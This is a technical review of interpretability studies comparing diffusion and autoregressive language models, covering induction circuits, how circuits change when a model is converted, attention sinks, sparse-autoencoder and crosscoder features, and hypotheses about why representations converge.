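| Where the copy can be | earlier in the text | earlier or later |

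Catruna and Radoi supported this account with several experiments. In the two-layer diffusion models, mean ablation of the main previous-token head raised the loss by 2.1 to 2.5 nats, and ablation of the main next-token head raised it by 1.6 to 2.1. Removing any other single first-layer head had a much smaller effect. Each model had four induction heads in the second layer. At the mask, these heads put 25 to 56% of their attention on the correct source token, compared with about 3% for the next-highest head. The same structure appeared with every seed, although at different head positions.

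They also tested cases where the two neighbours matched different parts of the text. For the gap in "X □ Y", the text contained "X A Q", which matches only on the left, and "J B Y", which matches only on the right. The models gave A and B almost equal probability. Ablating the previous-token head made B more likely, and ablating the next-token head made A more likely. Each pathway can therefore influence the prediction without the other.

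The circuit uses a slightly wider window than these two heads suggest. The gain was 2.28 nats when only one neighbour on each side matched the other copy, and 4.29 nats when two on each side matched. Longer matches added almost nothing.

### Induction from the left only

The diffusion models' advantage came from using context on both sides of the mask. To test this, Catruna and Radoi hid some of the four nearest tokens on each side and added masks elsewhere to keep the total number of masks constant. With both sides visible, the two-layer diffusion model gained 4.39 nats, close to the sum of its gains from each side alone. With only the left side visible, it gained 2.23 nats, against 3.46 for the autoregressive model. These left-side gains made the correct token about nine times as likely in the diffusion model and about 32 times as likely in the autoregressive one.

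The diffusion model may be weaker on the left because it has to divide the same 16 heads per layer between two directions. It may also be a weaker model overall after equal training. Its validation perplexity was 117.5, against 64.5 for the autoregressive model, although the diffusion figure is only an upper bound. Training the diffusion model until it predicts as well as the autoregressive model would help separate these explanations.

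The two circuits have a similar design, in which early heads record neighbouring words and later heads use these records to find and copy a token. This is better evidence of a shared computation than a similarity score would be, because it covers what each part does and what happens when it is removed. But Catruna and Radoi traced the circuit only in their diffusion models and compared it with the published description of the autoregressive circuit. They did not ablate heads in their own autoregressive models, so the matched training of the two kinds of model supports the comparison of scores more than the comparison of circuits.

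The results also come from very small models and random tokens. For the circuit analysis, Catruna and Radoi removed the normalisation steps from the diffusion models and retrained them briefly, which lowered the two-layer score from 4.13 to 3.67. Nobody has yet traced the same circuit in LLaDA, which has many other ways to copy a word because it has feed-forward blocks and 32 layers.

### How diffusion models track the mask ratio

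The diffusion models also estimate what fraction of the input is masked, which autoregressive models have no obvious need to do. Catruna and Radoi did not give the models this fraction, but a linear probe explained 82 to 91% of its variance after the first attention layer, at both masked and visible positions. The probe explained almost none at the embeddings, so attention must have gathered the information from the rest of the text.

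The models use this estimate to set their confidence. When Catruna and Radoi kept the words around a mask fixed and masked more distant ones, the entropy of the prediction rose by 0.29 to 0.45 nats. (Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads probability over the possible tokens.) This result alone is ambiguous, because masking distant words also removes information that might have helped the model predict the token.

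Catruna and Radoi avoided this problem in a second experiment. They took the hidden-state component that encodes the mask ratio in a heavily masked text and inserted it at the same position in a lightly masked one. The visible words stayed the same, but entropy moved 13 to 88% of the way to its level in the heavily masked text, about 40% on average. A random change of the same size had little effect. They expected only a partial shift, because later layers can recompute the ratio from the other positions.

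Induction does not seem to depend on this signal. When two neighbours on each side of the mask were visible, the two-layer model's gain rose slightly, from 4.31 to 4.71 nats, as masking increased to 90%. When those neighbours were masked instead, the gain fell to about 0.5 nats. So a diffusion model can combine a circuit that resembles an autoregressive one with a signal specific to its own training.

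An autoregressive model may have something comparable, because the number of words before a position also affects how certain its prediction should be. Repeating the insertion experiment with a component that encodes position would test this.

### Circuits before and after conversion

Kong, Lee and Jo study much larger models in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*. They compare two diffusion models with the autoregressive models they were converted from: Dream with Qwen2.5-7B, and DiffuLLaMA with Llama 2 7B. The comparisons show how much of the original circuit survived the conversion.

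They used four tasks, with examples like these:

| Task | Example | Answer | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect-object identification | Mary and John went out. John gave the key to □ | Mary | prefix |
| Greater-than | A film came out in 1975 and became popular in □ | 1976 | prefix |
| Countdown | Make 24 from 4, 6 and 8 | 6 × (8 − 4) | global |
| Semantic infilling | The cook chopped the □ and added them to the soup | fresh vegetables | global |

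The prefix tasks depend mainly on earlier text, while the global tasks also depend on later text or on a constraint over the whole answer. Kong and colleagues sorted the tasks into these groups by measuring how much Dream's uncertainty about a target token fell when the model was given the text after that token. The same measurement on LLaDA produced the same groups.

For each model and task, they scored all edges with EAP-IG and kept the 1,000 with the largest scores. They then compared these sets in two ways. Edge overlap is the number of edges in both sets divided by the number in either set:

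$$J = \frac{|E_{\text{AR}} \cap E_{\text{diff}}|}{|E_{\text{AR}} \cup E_{\text{diff}}|}.$$

The depth centre of gravity is the average layer, weighted by attribution:

$$\text{centre} = \frac{\sum_l l\,A_l}{\sum_l A_l},$$

where $A_l$ is the total score of the components in layer $l$. If half of the attribution is in layer 4 and half in layer 20, the centre is 12, even though nothing important happens in layer 12.

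The table also includes the overlap between the 100 highest-scoring components in each model.

| Task | Models | Edge overlap | Component overlap | Centre, autoregressive | Centre, diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Qwen2.5, Dream | 0.193 | 0.105 | 17.5 | 20.4 |
| | Llama 2, DiffuLLaMA | 0.088 | 0.124 | 18.2 | 19.8 |
| Greater-than | Qwen2.5, Dream | 0.290 | 0.515 | 18.7 | 14.4 |
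| | Llama 2, DiffuLLaMA | 0.054 | 0.117 | 17.3 | 11.7 |
| Countdown | Qwen2.5, Dream | 0.008 | 0.093 | 16.5 | 4.8 |
| | Llama 2, DiffuLLaMA | 0.032 | 0.081 | 17.1 | 5.3 |
| Semantic infilling | Qwen2.5, Dream | 0.225 | 0.429 | 13.7 | 3.8 |
| | Llama 2, DiffuLLaMA | 0.018 | 0.124 | 13.1 | 3.9 |

An overlap of 0.193 means that Qwen2.5 and Dream share about 324 of the 1,000 edges in each circuit on the indirect-object task. On Countdown, they share about 16. Both numbers are above chance, since two random sets of 1,000 edges would share about one. This estimate is based on a total of about 936,000 edges in Qwen2.5-7B, counted the same way as in GPT-2 small.

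Kong and colleagues conclude that conversion keeps the original circuits when they suit the task, but reorganises them when the task needs information from the whole text. On Countdown, the circuit's centre moves from the middle of the network to its early layers in both pairs of models. It moved in the same direction for every number of edges they tried between 50 and 1,000, and when they resampled the prompts.

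Two ablations suggest that the identified components are important. On the indirect-object task, removing the shared edges lowered accuracy to 28.1%, while removing the same number of random unshared edges left it at 92.4%. On Countdown, zeroing the outputs of selected components in layers 2 to 8 of the diffusion model lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 35.2%, while zeroing those of random or later components left it at 89.4%.

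The first ablation shows that the shared edges matter, but the control edges were not matched to them by attribution score. Edges that rank high in both models probably have higher scores than random unshared edges, so removing them might do more damage even if sharing made no difference. The second ablation was not repeated on an autoregressive model. Every later layer depends on the early ones, so removing the top-ranked early components from Qwen2.5 might hurt it as much as the same ablation hurts the diffusion model. The accuracy of 91.2% is also puzzling because it fits neither set of problems. Dream solved only 47.7% of the full Countdown set and DiffuLLaMA 32.2%, while both solved every problem in the sets used for circuit analysis.

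### Problems with the split between prefix and global tasks

Semantic infilling fits the conclusion poorly. It is a global task whose circuit supposedly changed a lot, and the circuit's centre does move about ten layers earlier in Dream. But Dream kept more of Qwen2.5's important edges on this task (an overlap of 0.225) than on the indirect-object task (0.193), where the circuit supposedly survived. The two measures can disagree because the centre weights components by attribution, while overlap counts every retained edge equally. Dream may use many of the same edges but rely more heavily on the early ones.

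The size of that shift also depends on the number of denoising steps. On semantic infilling, Dream's centre is at layer 3.8 with three steps, 10.6 with two and 10.7 with four. It is earlier than Qwen2.5's in every case, but only by about three layers with two or four steps. The three-step result, which is the one in the main table, shows by far the largest shift. On greater-than, changing the number of steps from two to eight moved Dream's centre by only half a layer. Kong and colleagues did not report this test for Countdown, which has the longest answers and the most denoising steps (12 or 13).

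Component overlap does not separate the two groups either. Between Qwen2.5 and Dream it is 0.105 on the indirect-object task and 0.093 on Countdown, a difference well within the uncertainty of each estimate. DiffuLLaMA shares few edges with Llama 2 on any task, including both prefix tasks. The clearest pattern the two pairs share is that the centre moves further towards the early layers on global tasks. The evidence that conversion preserves prefix circuits comes mostly from Dream.

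Kong and colleagues analysed only examples that both models in a pair solved. This avoids comparing a successful computation with a failed one, but it leaves out much of Countdown. Qwen2.5 solved 23.6% of the 2,500 problems and Dream solved 47.7%. The analysis covers only the 507 problems (20.3%) that both solved, which excludes more than half of those Dream solved. Diffusion training is most likely to have added something new on the excluded problems, so the analysis may underestimate the change. On the indirect-object task, by contrast, the shared set covers 86.1% of the examples.

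A low overlap is also hard to interpret without knowing how much the circuit varies within one model. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, resampled the data for three tasks and ran EAP-IG again on the same models. The resulting circuits had an average overlap of 0.561. Changing the method's settings sometimes lowered the overlap with a typical circuit below 0.1. The models were smaller than Qwen2.5 and Dream, and the circuits were much smaller, so these numbers are not a direct baseline, but they show that an overlap of 1 is unrealistic even within one model.

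The wording of the prompt can also change the circuit. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) found that GPT-2 small used almost entirely different circuits for two groups of subject–verb agreement templates. Méloux and colleagues found that paraphrasing had a milder effect, with an average overlap of 0.799. A row of masks could change a circuit in the same way as a new template. At the start of a Countdown answer, Dream's input contains 12 masks and Qwen2.5's contains none, so some of the difference between the two models may come from the input.

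When Kong and colleagues corrupted the indirect-object sentences in a different way, the overlap between the autoregressive and diffusion circuits rose from 0.193 to 0.390. Both circuits stayed centred in the later layers of their models, so their depth was more stable than their edges.

The components in a diffusion model's circuit overlapped by more than 70% from one denoising step to another, although the edges between them varied more. Changes between steps are therefore unlikely to explain the low component overlap with the autoregressive models on Countdown.

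Shared edges can also carry different information. Kong and colleagues applied each model's output layer to the outputs of individual components. On the indirect-object task, some of Qwen2.5's most important heads strongly favoured names such as "Dan" and "Ben". Dream's important components were less specific, and two of them favoured "Browser" and "Kremlin". Even on this task, which they consider the best preserved, information about names seems to have spread over more components. This method is only a rough guide, because later layers may have to process a component's output before it affects the prediction.

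### Attention sinks

Attention sinks, tokens that receive a disproportionate share of attention, are another way to compare the models' mechanisms. A head's attention weights at each position must add up to 1, even when no token is relevant. In that case, the head can add very little to the hidden state by putting most of its weight on a token with a small value vector (the information attention takes from that token).

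Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, found that sinks in diffusion models have unusually short value vectors. Their average length was 2.36 in LLaDA, compared with 7.60 for other tokens, and 3.15 in Dream, compared with 7.79. Sinks in autoregressive models also have unusually short value vectors, so both kinds of model probably use sinks for the same purpose.

Autoregressive and diffusion models differ in where their attention sinks are. Myrzakhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models*, tracked the average position of the sinks during generation. It barely moved in Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, but its variance was orders of magnitude larger in LLaDA and Dream. In an autoregressive model, the first token is a natural sink because it is the only one that every position can see. With bidirectional attention, every position can see every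 token, so any token can be a sink. Dream started from the weights of Qwen2.5, whose sinks barely move, so conversion to a diffusion model changed this part of the mechanism.

Rulli and colleagues tested how much the models depend on their sinks by blocking attention to the strongest ones in each head. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K.

| Sinks blocked | Llama 3.1 8B | LLaDA-8B | Dream-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
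| 0 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.75 |

Llama fails when one token is removed, while the diffusion models perform almost as well without it. Rulli and colleagues suggest that bidirectional attention gives information other routes through the model, and that a diffusion model can postpone predictions made uncertain by the removal.

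The test differed slightly between the two kinds of model. Rulli and colleagues found the sinks in the diffusion models from the whole attention map at the previous step, but in Llama they used only the attention of the last token. In a diffusion model, the sink may have moved by the next step, or another token with a small value vector may take over. The result therefore shows that diffusion models do not depend on one particular token, but they may still need a sink somewhere.

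Zhang and colleagues' main experiment suggests that sinks help diffusion models. They gave each model a permanent sink by adding a token that attends only to itself but is visible to every other position. This raised accuracy on ARC-Easy from 44.7% to 55.5% in a 0.5-billion-parameter model converted from Qwen2.5, and from 32.2% to 40.9% in a model of the same size trained from scratch. In a converted model with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy rose less, from 65.5% to 68.2%. The models learned to send much of their attention to the new token, and it worked about equally well at the start or the end of the text.

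Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing the Attention Floating Mechanism in Masked Diffusion Models*, call the moving pattern "attention floating". They found that the tokens with the most attention receive a smaller share of it in LLaDA and Dream than in Llama and Qwen, and that their positions change between layers as well as between steps. About 61% of these tokens were line breaks, 29% were end-of-text symbols and only about 2% were masks, whereas Rulli and colleagues found that masks made up 37% of LLaDA's sinks and 32% of Dream's. Part of the gap may arise because Dai and colleagues averaged attention over all heads before looking for these tokens, which would hide a mask that is a sink for only a few heads, while Rulli and colleagues examined each head separately.

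Dai and colleagues also looked for retrieval heads, which attend to the relevant part of a long text when the model produces its answer. In the diffusion models, most of these heads were in the middle and later layers. This complicates the idea that diffusion models move computation towards early layers, and fits better with Kong and colleagues' result for the indirect-object task, which also requires the model to find a word in the preceding text.

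Dai and colleagues believe that attention floating helps diffusion models use information from the prompt. Adding retrieved documents raised LLaDA's average score on knowledge questions by 25.7 points and Dream's by 13.2, compared with 7.4 for Llama and 9.6 for Qwen. But they did not block the floating tokens to see whether the advantage disappeared. LLaDA also had the lowest score of the four models without documents, so it had the most room to improve. Rulli and colleagues found that blocking the strongest sinks hardly affected the diffusion models, which is another reason to doubt the explanation, but they tested mathematics and programming rather than questions about documents.

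## Features found with sparse autoencoders and crosscoders

A sparse autoencoder represents each hidden state as a combination of a few features, without starting from a particular task as circuit analysis does. Ideally, each feature responds to something a person can name. Researchers have trained sparse autoencoders on several diffusion models and found many interpretable features. But nobody seems to have published a test of whether an autoregressive model and a diffusion model have the same features. Researchers have already used suitable methods to compare other pairs of models.

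### How a sparse autoencoder works

For a hidden state $x$, the autoencoder computes

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_E\, x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D f + b_D.$$

Each entry of $f$ is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of $W_D$ is the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. These columns form the dictionary, which has several times more features than the hidden state has numbers. Training minimises

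$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i,$$

where the second term penalises using many features. The TopK variant controls this more directly, by keeping only the $k$ largest activations and setting the rest to zero.

Suppose the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the hidden state is (3, 4). The first two features can reconstruct it exactly with activations of 3 and 4, at a penalty of $7\lambda$. The third can do it alone with an activation of 5, at a penalty of $5\lambda$, so training favours the third.

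In an autoregressive model, each position in a text provides one state per layer for training a sparse autoencoder. A diffusion model's states also depend on which tokens are masked. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang and colleagues draw a mask ratio between 0 and 1 for each text, as in the diffusion model's own training, then train one autoencoder on states at masked positions and another on states at visible positions. For example, "The key opened the □ door" provides one state for the first autoencoder and five for the second.

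Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026), in *Steering Without Breaking*, also sample mask ratios uniformly, but train a single autoencoder per layer. They tested whether features in MDLM still separated positive from negative reviews, and sports from business news, as the mask ratio changed. For 65 to 90% of the best features, depending on the layer and task, the standard deviation of the separation strength was less than 25% of its mean. Elsewhere the paper reports variation below 15%, but only 20 to 60% of the features meet that threshold. A few features changed a lot. One sentiment feature's effect size rose from 0.007 in nearly clean text to 0.170 in almost fully masked text, so a comparison on clean text alone would miss it.

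### Matched dictionaries in DLM-Scope

Wang and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 16,000 features for Dream and Qwen2.5, and for LLaDA and Llama 3. Within each pair they used the same six layers, the same text source and the same token budget. They measured how faithful the reconstructions were in two ways, the first of which is explained variance:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x\|^2}.$$

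In the diffusion models, explained variance rose with the number of active features, and deeper layers needed more features to reach the same level. The formula for explained variance does not subtract the average state, so LLaDA's one dominant channel could inflate the result, as it does with cosine similarity. The autoencoder can supply a constant value through $b_D$ without using any feature.

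The second measure avoids this problem. Wang and colleagues replaced the hidden states at one layer with their reconstructions, ran the remaining layers and recorded the change in the model's prediction loss. A reconstruction discards information, so the loss should rise, and it generally did in Qwen2.5. But in Dream, replacing the hidden states at early layers lowered the loss when the autoencoder used few features. LLaDA showed the same effect, which was absent or much weaker in the autoregressive models.

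Wang and colleagues do not establish the cause. Redundant early layers might explain it in LLaDA, which still works with several of them missing, but Dream tolerates missing layers much less well. Alternatively, the reconstruction might make an overconfident model less confident. If a model gives 99% probability to answers that are right 90% of the time, and the remaining 1% to a single alternative, its average loss is 0.47 nats. Lowering its confidence to 90% reduces the loss to 0.33 nats without changing any answer. Measuring accuracy alongside the loss would test this explanation.

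To check whether the features were interpretable, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o mini describe each feature from the passages that activated it most, then use the description to predict which passages in a new set would activate the feature. GPT-4o mini classified all 14 passages correctly for a Dream feature that responds to the letters "ht", 13 for one about the Internet of Things, and only 4 for one described as responding to the letter "e".

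They also steered the models by adding a feature's direction to the hidden states during generation, and scored the text for the intended concept and fluency. The better of Dream's two autoencoders beat Qwen2.5's at five of the six layers. Dream's lead was largest at layer 27 (0.38 against −0.02), while Qwen2.5 was slightly ahead at layer 14 (0.14 against 0.11). They steered Dream at every position in each of 30 denoising steps, so its advantage may come from repeated intervention on the whole text rather than from cleaner features.

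### Transfer to the instruction-tuned model

Wang and colleagues also tested whether a sparse autoencoder still works after the model is trained further. They inserted autoencoders trained on the base version of Dream into the instruction-tuned version, and compared them with autoencoders trained on the instruction-tuned version. Both sets performed almost identically at layers 1 to 23, but at layer 27 the base model's autoencoder raised the loss much more than the instruction-tuned model's did. Instruction tuning therefore seems to change the deepest states most, at least in directions that matter for predictions.

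A dictionary can also describe how a token's state changes during generation. On GSM8K, Dream answered 8% of problems correctly when it filled positions in random order, and 56 to 59% with orders that filled the positions it was most confident about first. With the confidence-based orders, features at masked positions changed a lot early and then settled, while features in deep layers kept changing after the token was fixed. In an autoregressive model, the states of earlier tokens stay fixed, so their features don't change after the token is generated.

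### Where and when tokens become readable

Zhou and colleagues measured at which layer and denoising step the final token becomes readable in four diffusion models. They applied each model's output layer to its intermediate states and counted how often the top prediction matched the token the model eventually produced. In MDLM, this agreement rose gradually with both depth and denoising progress:

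| MDLM layer (of 12) | First step | Halfway | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% | 11.3% | 20.9% |
| 6 | 3.8% | 37.9% | 54.9% |
| 9 | 3.8% | 53.3% | 77.4% |
| 12 | 3.6% | 60.1% | 86.9% |

SEDD showed a similar gradual pattern. In the larger models, agreement jumped at one layer, 22 in Dream and 26 in LLaDA. The jump appears in both a converted model (Dream) and a native one (LLaDA), so conversion does not explain it. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference between the gradual and sudden patterns to size, but the larger models also have different architectures and more than twice as many layers. They did not test an autoregressive model, so it is unclear whether the pattern is related to diffusion.

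Part of the rise in agreement in MDLM comes from tokens that are already visible. Agreement at visible positions was above 80% from the sixth layer on, and the number of visible positions grows at each step. At masked positions, agreement in the last layer rose only from 3.6% to 53.1%.

The method can also miss information that is present. MDLM's output layer adjusts its calculation to the noise level, and without that adjustment agreement never exceeded about 8%. The early layers of Dream and LLaDA may likewise contain information about the final token in a form their output layers cannot decode.

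Features for broader properties of the text appeared at different times. In MDLM's deepest analysed layer, topic features completed half of their rise within the first 2% of denoising, while sentiment features took 23%. In LLaDA's deepest analysed layer, about 72% of the rise in sentiment features came in the first eighth of the process. All of Dream's features rose in the last quarter, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to its initialisation from autoregressive weights. However, the evidence for this explanation comes from only one converted model, which also had its own sampler and number of steps.

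### Interpretable features can still differ

Features with the same label can differ between models. A judge may label a feature "Internet of Things" in both, although one fires on the phrase and the other on whatever follows it. Different dictionaries can also describe identical states. An autoencoder with only the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) would describe the state (3, 4) with two features, while another with a direction along (3, 4) could use one. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that separately trained autoencoders learn mostly different features, even when only the random seed differs.

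Zhou and colleagues compared features only among diffusion models. For each of 50 features in MDLM, they found the feature in another model whose direction had the highest cosine similarity. These similarities averaged about 0.08 with SEDD, 0.23 with Dream and 0.15 with LLaDA. MDLM and SEDD have the same architecture and training text but different losses, whereas MDLM, Dream and LLaDA all use a masked loss. They conclude that the training objective shapes features more than architecture does.

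The comparison does not support this conclusion because it used different methods for different pairs of models. The method for MDLM and SEDD compares the raw directions of features, although separately trained models need not share coordinates. The best match among 50 random directions in 768 dimensions has an average cosine of about 0.08, so the score is what chance would give. Two models with the same features could also get this score if their coordinates differed. The method for the other pairs avoids this problem by using each model's output layer to convert a feature's direction into vocabulary scores, then comparing the scores for tokens in both vocabularies.

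MDLM and SEDD share a tokenizer, so the vocabulary method would work for them too. It would also work between MDLM and GPT-2, and would be one of the simplest ways to compare features between a diffusion and an autoregressive model. The baseline would need to be the best match among shuffled features, because the best of 50 matches is above average even when the features are unrelated.

### Matching features by when they fire

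A more general test ignores directions and asks whether two features are active on the same tokens. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, used it to compare Pythia-160M, a transformer, with Mamba-130M. Mamba has no attention and carries information forward in a running summary of the text. Both models are autoregressive and have the same tokenizer and training data. The test had four steps:

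1. Train an autoencoder with 24,576 features at every layer of both models.
2. Run one million tokens of web text through both and record every feature's activations.
3. Correlate each Pythia feature with every Mamba feature, across all layers, and keep the highest correlation.
4. Repeat the search with a second Pythia model trained from another seed, and with new autoencoders trained on the original Pythia.

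| Pythia's features matched with | Mean best correlation |
|---|---|
| new autoencoders on the same model | 0.81 |
| another Pythia seed | 0.76 |
| Mamba | 0.74 |

The first row is the highest score to expect in practice, since even the same model does not score 1. Changing the architecture lowered the score only slightly more than changing the seed did. Individual neurons, however, had almost no counterparts across the two models. Mamba's score is probably a little higher because it has 24 layers to Pythia's 12, which gave the search twice as many candidates.

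Matched features with correlations near 1 mostly fired on single tokens, such as a suffix or a punctuation mark, while more complex features usually scored between 0.3 and 0.8. Both models receive the same token as input, so a shared feature for a comma is weak evidence that they learned similar representations. Untrained models would again provide a baseline.

Wang and colleagues have already trained the dictionaries needed to repeat this test on Dream and Qwen2.5, which share a tokenizer. On clean text, a researcher would use the dictionary for visible positions, and the results for complex features would matter most. For masked positions, the researcher would first have to pair the states so that both models are predicting the same word. Checking neighbouring positions would also be useful, because Wang, Ge and colleagues found that Mamba often stores information about a token one position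 later.

Matched features in Pythia and Mamba usually occurred at the same relative depth, with a feature in layer $l$ of Pythia matching one near layer $2l$ of Mamba. If matches were consistently deeper in LLaDA than in Llama 3, this would suggest, as with CKA, that LLaDA forms similar representations later in the network, not that its representations differ.

### Applying one model's dictionary to another

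Another test is to insert Qwen2.5's autoencoder into Dream, as Wang and colleagues did between the base and instruction-tuned versions of Dream. Dream was converted from Qwen2.5 and kept its coordinate system, so the test doesn't need a learned map between the two models. If Qwen2.5's autoencoder reconstructed Dream's states almost as well as Dream's own autoencoder did, Dream probably kept most of Qwen2.5's features. The same test on LLaDA and Llama 3 would need a learned map, as in stitching.

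Other researchers have built dictionaries for several autoregressive models at once. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026), for example, maps the models' states into a common space and trains an autoencoder there on four models. It reports that the autoencoder left 13 to 15% of the variance unexplained for those four and 11% for OLMo, which it was not trained on. Among 590 candidate features, the inputs that most activated a feature in one model had a median overlap of 0.57 with those that most activated it in another.

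Ognev and colleagues instead gave each of four models its own encoder and decoder but trained them all to share one set of features. The shared features explained 80.3% of the variance on average, compared with 83.1% for separate autoencoders. Researchers can also freeze the features and train only a new encoder and decoder for another model, which could be a diffusion model.

Good reconstruction would be weaker evidence of similarity here than in the Dream test, because the new encoder and decoder adapt to the new model. The original training also optimizes for reconstructing one model's states from another's activations. A stricter test selects features using each model's activations alone and checks whether they fire on the same tokens. In that test, feature activations correlated 1.8 times as strongly across models as those from separate autoencoders whose features were matched afterwards.

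### Crosscoders and their bias towards shared features

A crosscoder is a single dictionary trained on the hidden states of two models at once. A note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability journal, introduced the method. Each feature has one activation $f_i$ but a separate direction in each model:

$$\hat{x}^A = \sum_i f_i\, d_i^A, \qquad \hat{x}^B = \sum_i f_i\, d_i^B.$$

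The lengths of the two directions indicate which model uses the feature:

$$R_i = \frac{\|d_i^A\|}{\|d_i^A\| + \|d_i^B\|}.$$

A value near 0.5 means the feature is shared, a value near 1 means it belongs only to model A, and a value near 0 means it belongs only to model B.

Crosscoder training favours shared features because they reduce the reconstruction error for both models, while an exclusive feature takes up the same dictionary space and reduces the error for only one. The crosscoder may even merge unrelated features. Suppose model A has a feature for contract law and model B has one for archaic spelling. Old statutes activate both features, so one dictionary entry could roughly stand in for them. Its $R_i$ would be near 0.5, although the models represent different things.

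Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, report this kind of overstatement. They compared an ordinary five-layer transformer with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its feed-forward blocks. A standard crosscoder classified many features as shared even though their directions in the two models had a cosine similarity near zero. They conclude that crosscoders overestimate sharing when the two models' states differ substantially. However, the low similarities are weak evidence for this, because they trained the models independently and even a truly shared feature could have unrelated directions in the two coordinate systems.

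Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, provide better evidence from synthetic data, where it is known which concepts the models share. They generated states for two artificial models from 2,048 concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model, and gave the second model different coordinates. Standard crosscoders learned the exclusive concepts later than the shared ones and missed more of them when the dictionary was small.

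To fix this, they reserve some features for each model. A feature reserved for A cannot help reconstruct B, so training does not push it to become shared. In the synthetic test, this version found more of the exclusive concepts but also mislabelled more shared concepts as exclusive. They then compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3-8B, reserving 5% of the features. One of Qwen's reserved features controlled censorship and alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and one of Llama's reserved features controlled claims of American exceptionalism.

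A different remedy, from a later note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, is to designate some features as shared and lower their sparsity penalty. Chaudhari and colleagues used a version in which these features have the same direction in both models, which is reasonable for Dream and Qwen2.5 but not for LLaDA and Llama 3. Reserved features would suit the second pair better, because the shared features can still have different directions in each model.

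Reserving features cannot by itself show how much two models share, because the researcher decides how many to reserve. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore tested separately whether the reserved features were exclusive to one model. They used a linear map to carry a feature's direction into the other model, steered both models and had a language model judge how similar the effects were. Reserved features were more likely than the most one-sided features of a standard crosscoder to produce different effects in the two models.

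Giving an autoregressive and a diffusion model different inputs could also create false differences between them. If the diffusion model receives "The key opened the □ door" and the autoregressive model receives only "The key opened the", a feature for "a noun comes next" could look exclusive to the diffusion model because only that model received "door". The mask-ratio signal that Catruna and Radoi found in diffusion models would be a useful check on the crosscoder. If the crosscoder failed to assign this signal to the diffusion model on texts with varied mask ratios, it would probably miss subtler differences too.

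## What shared structure would show about what models learn

If a direct comparison found that LLaDA and Llama 3 have similar middle layers, the similarity could come from the statistics of their training text, from the transformer design they share, or from structure in the world that any good model has to capture. Dream and Qwen2.5 could also be similar just because Dream's training started from Qwen2.5's weights. Existing experiments only partly separate these explanations, and almost none include a diffusion language model. Whatever the cause, similar hidden states would not be enough to show that a finding, probe or steering direction from one kind of model works in the other.

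### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that neural networks with different objectives, data and even types of input are converging on one statistical model of reality. On this view, text and photographs are different records of the same events, so a model that learns enough from either will represent those events. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects.

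"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" first argues that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so models that learn more tasks have less room to differ. Diffusion training involves many more predictions than autoregressive training. If the argument is right, two diffusion models trained from different random seeds should be more alike than two autoregressive models. Small matched models would be enough to test this.

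The second argument is that larger models get closer to the best solution for their objective, so models whose objectives have similar best solutions become more alike as they grow. Perfect autoregressive and diffusion models would agree about the next token, but the diffusion model would also have to fill gaps using later words, so their best solutions overlap only partly. Prabhudesai and colleagues' matched models span enough sizes to test whether the similarity grows with size.

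The third argument is that networks tend to find simple solutions, and that this tendency is stronger in larger networks. It is weaker support for shared representations here, because the simplest way to predict the next token may not be the simplest way to fill any gap.

Huh and colleagues also worked out one version of the hypothesis mathematically, for contrastive learners that distinguish observations occurring close together from random pairs. With enough data, the dot product of two learned vectors approaches the pointwise mutual information of the two observations, plus a constant:

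$$f(a)\cdot f(b) \approx \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + c.$$

If "key" occurs in 1% of passages, "door" in 2% and both in 0.2%, the fraction is 10 and its logarithm is 2.3. A learner trained on photographs in which keys and doors appear, separately and together, at the same rates would get the same value, so both learners would arrange the two concepts in the same way. The proof assumes that each event has exactly one description and one appearance, which isn't true of real data. It also doesn't cover autoregressive or diffusion language models, because they predict tokens rather than classify pairs.

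Huh and colleagues tested the hypothesis by comparing language models with vision models on captioned images. Better language models shared more nearest neighbours with vision models, and Gröger and colleagues found that this trend remained after they corrected for chance. But the overlap Huh and colleagues measured reached only 0.16 out of 1, and they leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. They also acknowledge that text and images contain different information, which limits how similar the models can become. This limit would not apply to an autoregressive and a diffusion model trained on the same text, so such a pair should be an easier case for the hypothesis.

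*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that separately trained models share semantic structure but rejects the Platonic explanation. In Huh and colleagues' account, events underlie the data, but the paper argues that representations cannot converge on events because events are not representations. The mutual-information version of the account avoids this problem by specifying a definite endpoint, but that endpoint describes how often events occur together, which is much less than a full model of reality.

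### Four explanations of similarity

| Explanation | What it predicts | Comparison that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics of shared text | Similarity falls when the models learn from different corpora | Matched models of both kinds, trained on the same corpus and on different ones |
| Transformer design | Untrained models are already similar, and similarity falls if one model is not a transformer | Untrained models, and a diffusion model built on another architecture |
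| Inherited weights | A converted model resembles its parent more than other autoregressive models | Native models, and models converted from different parents |
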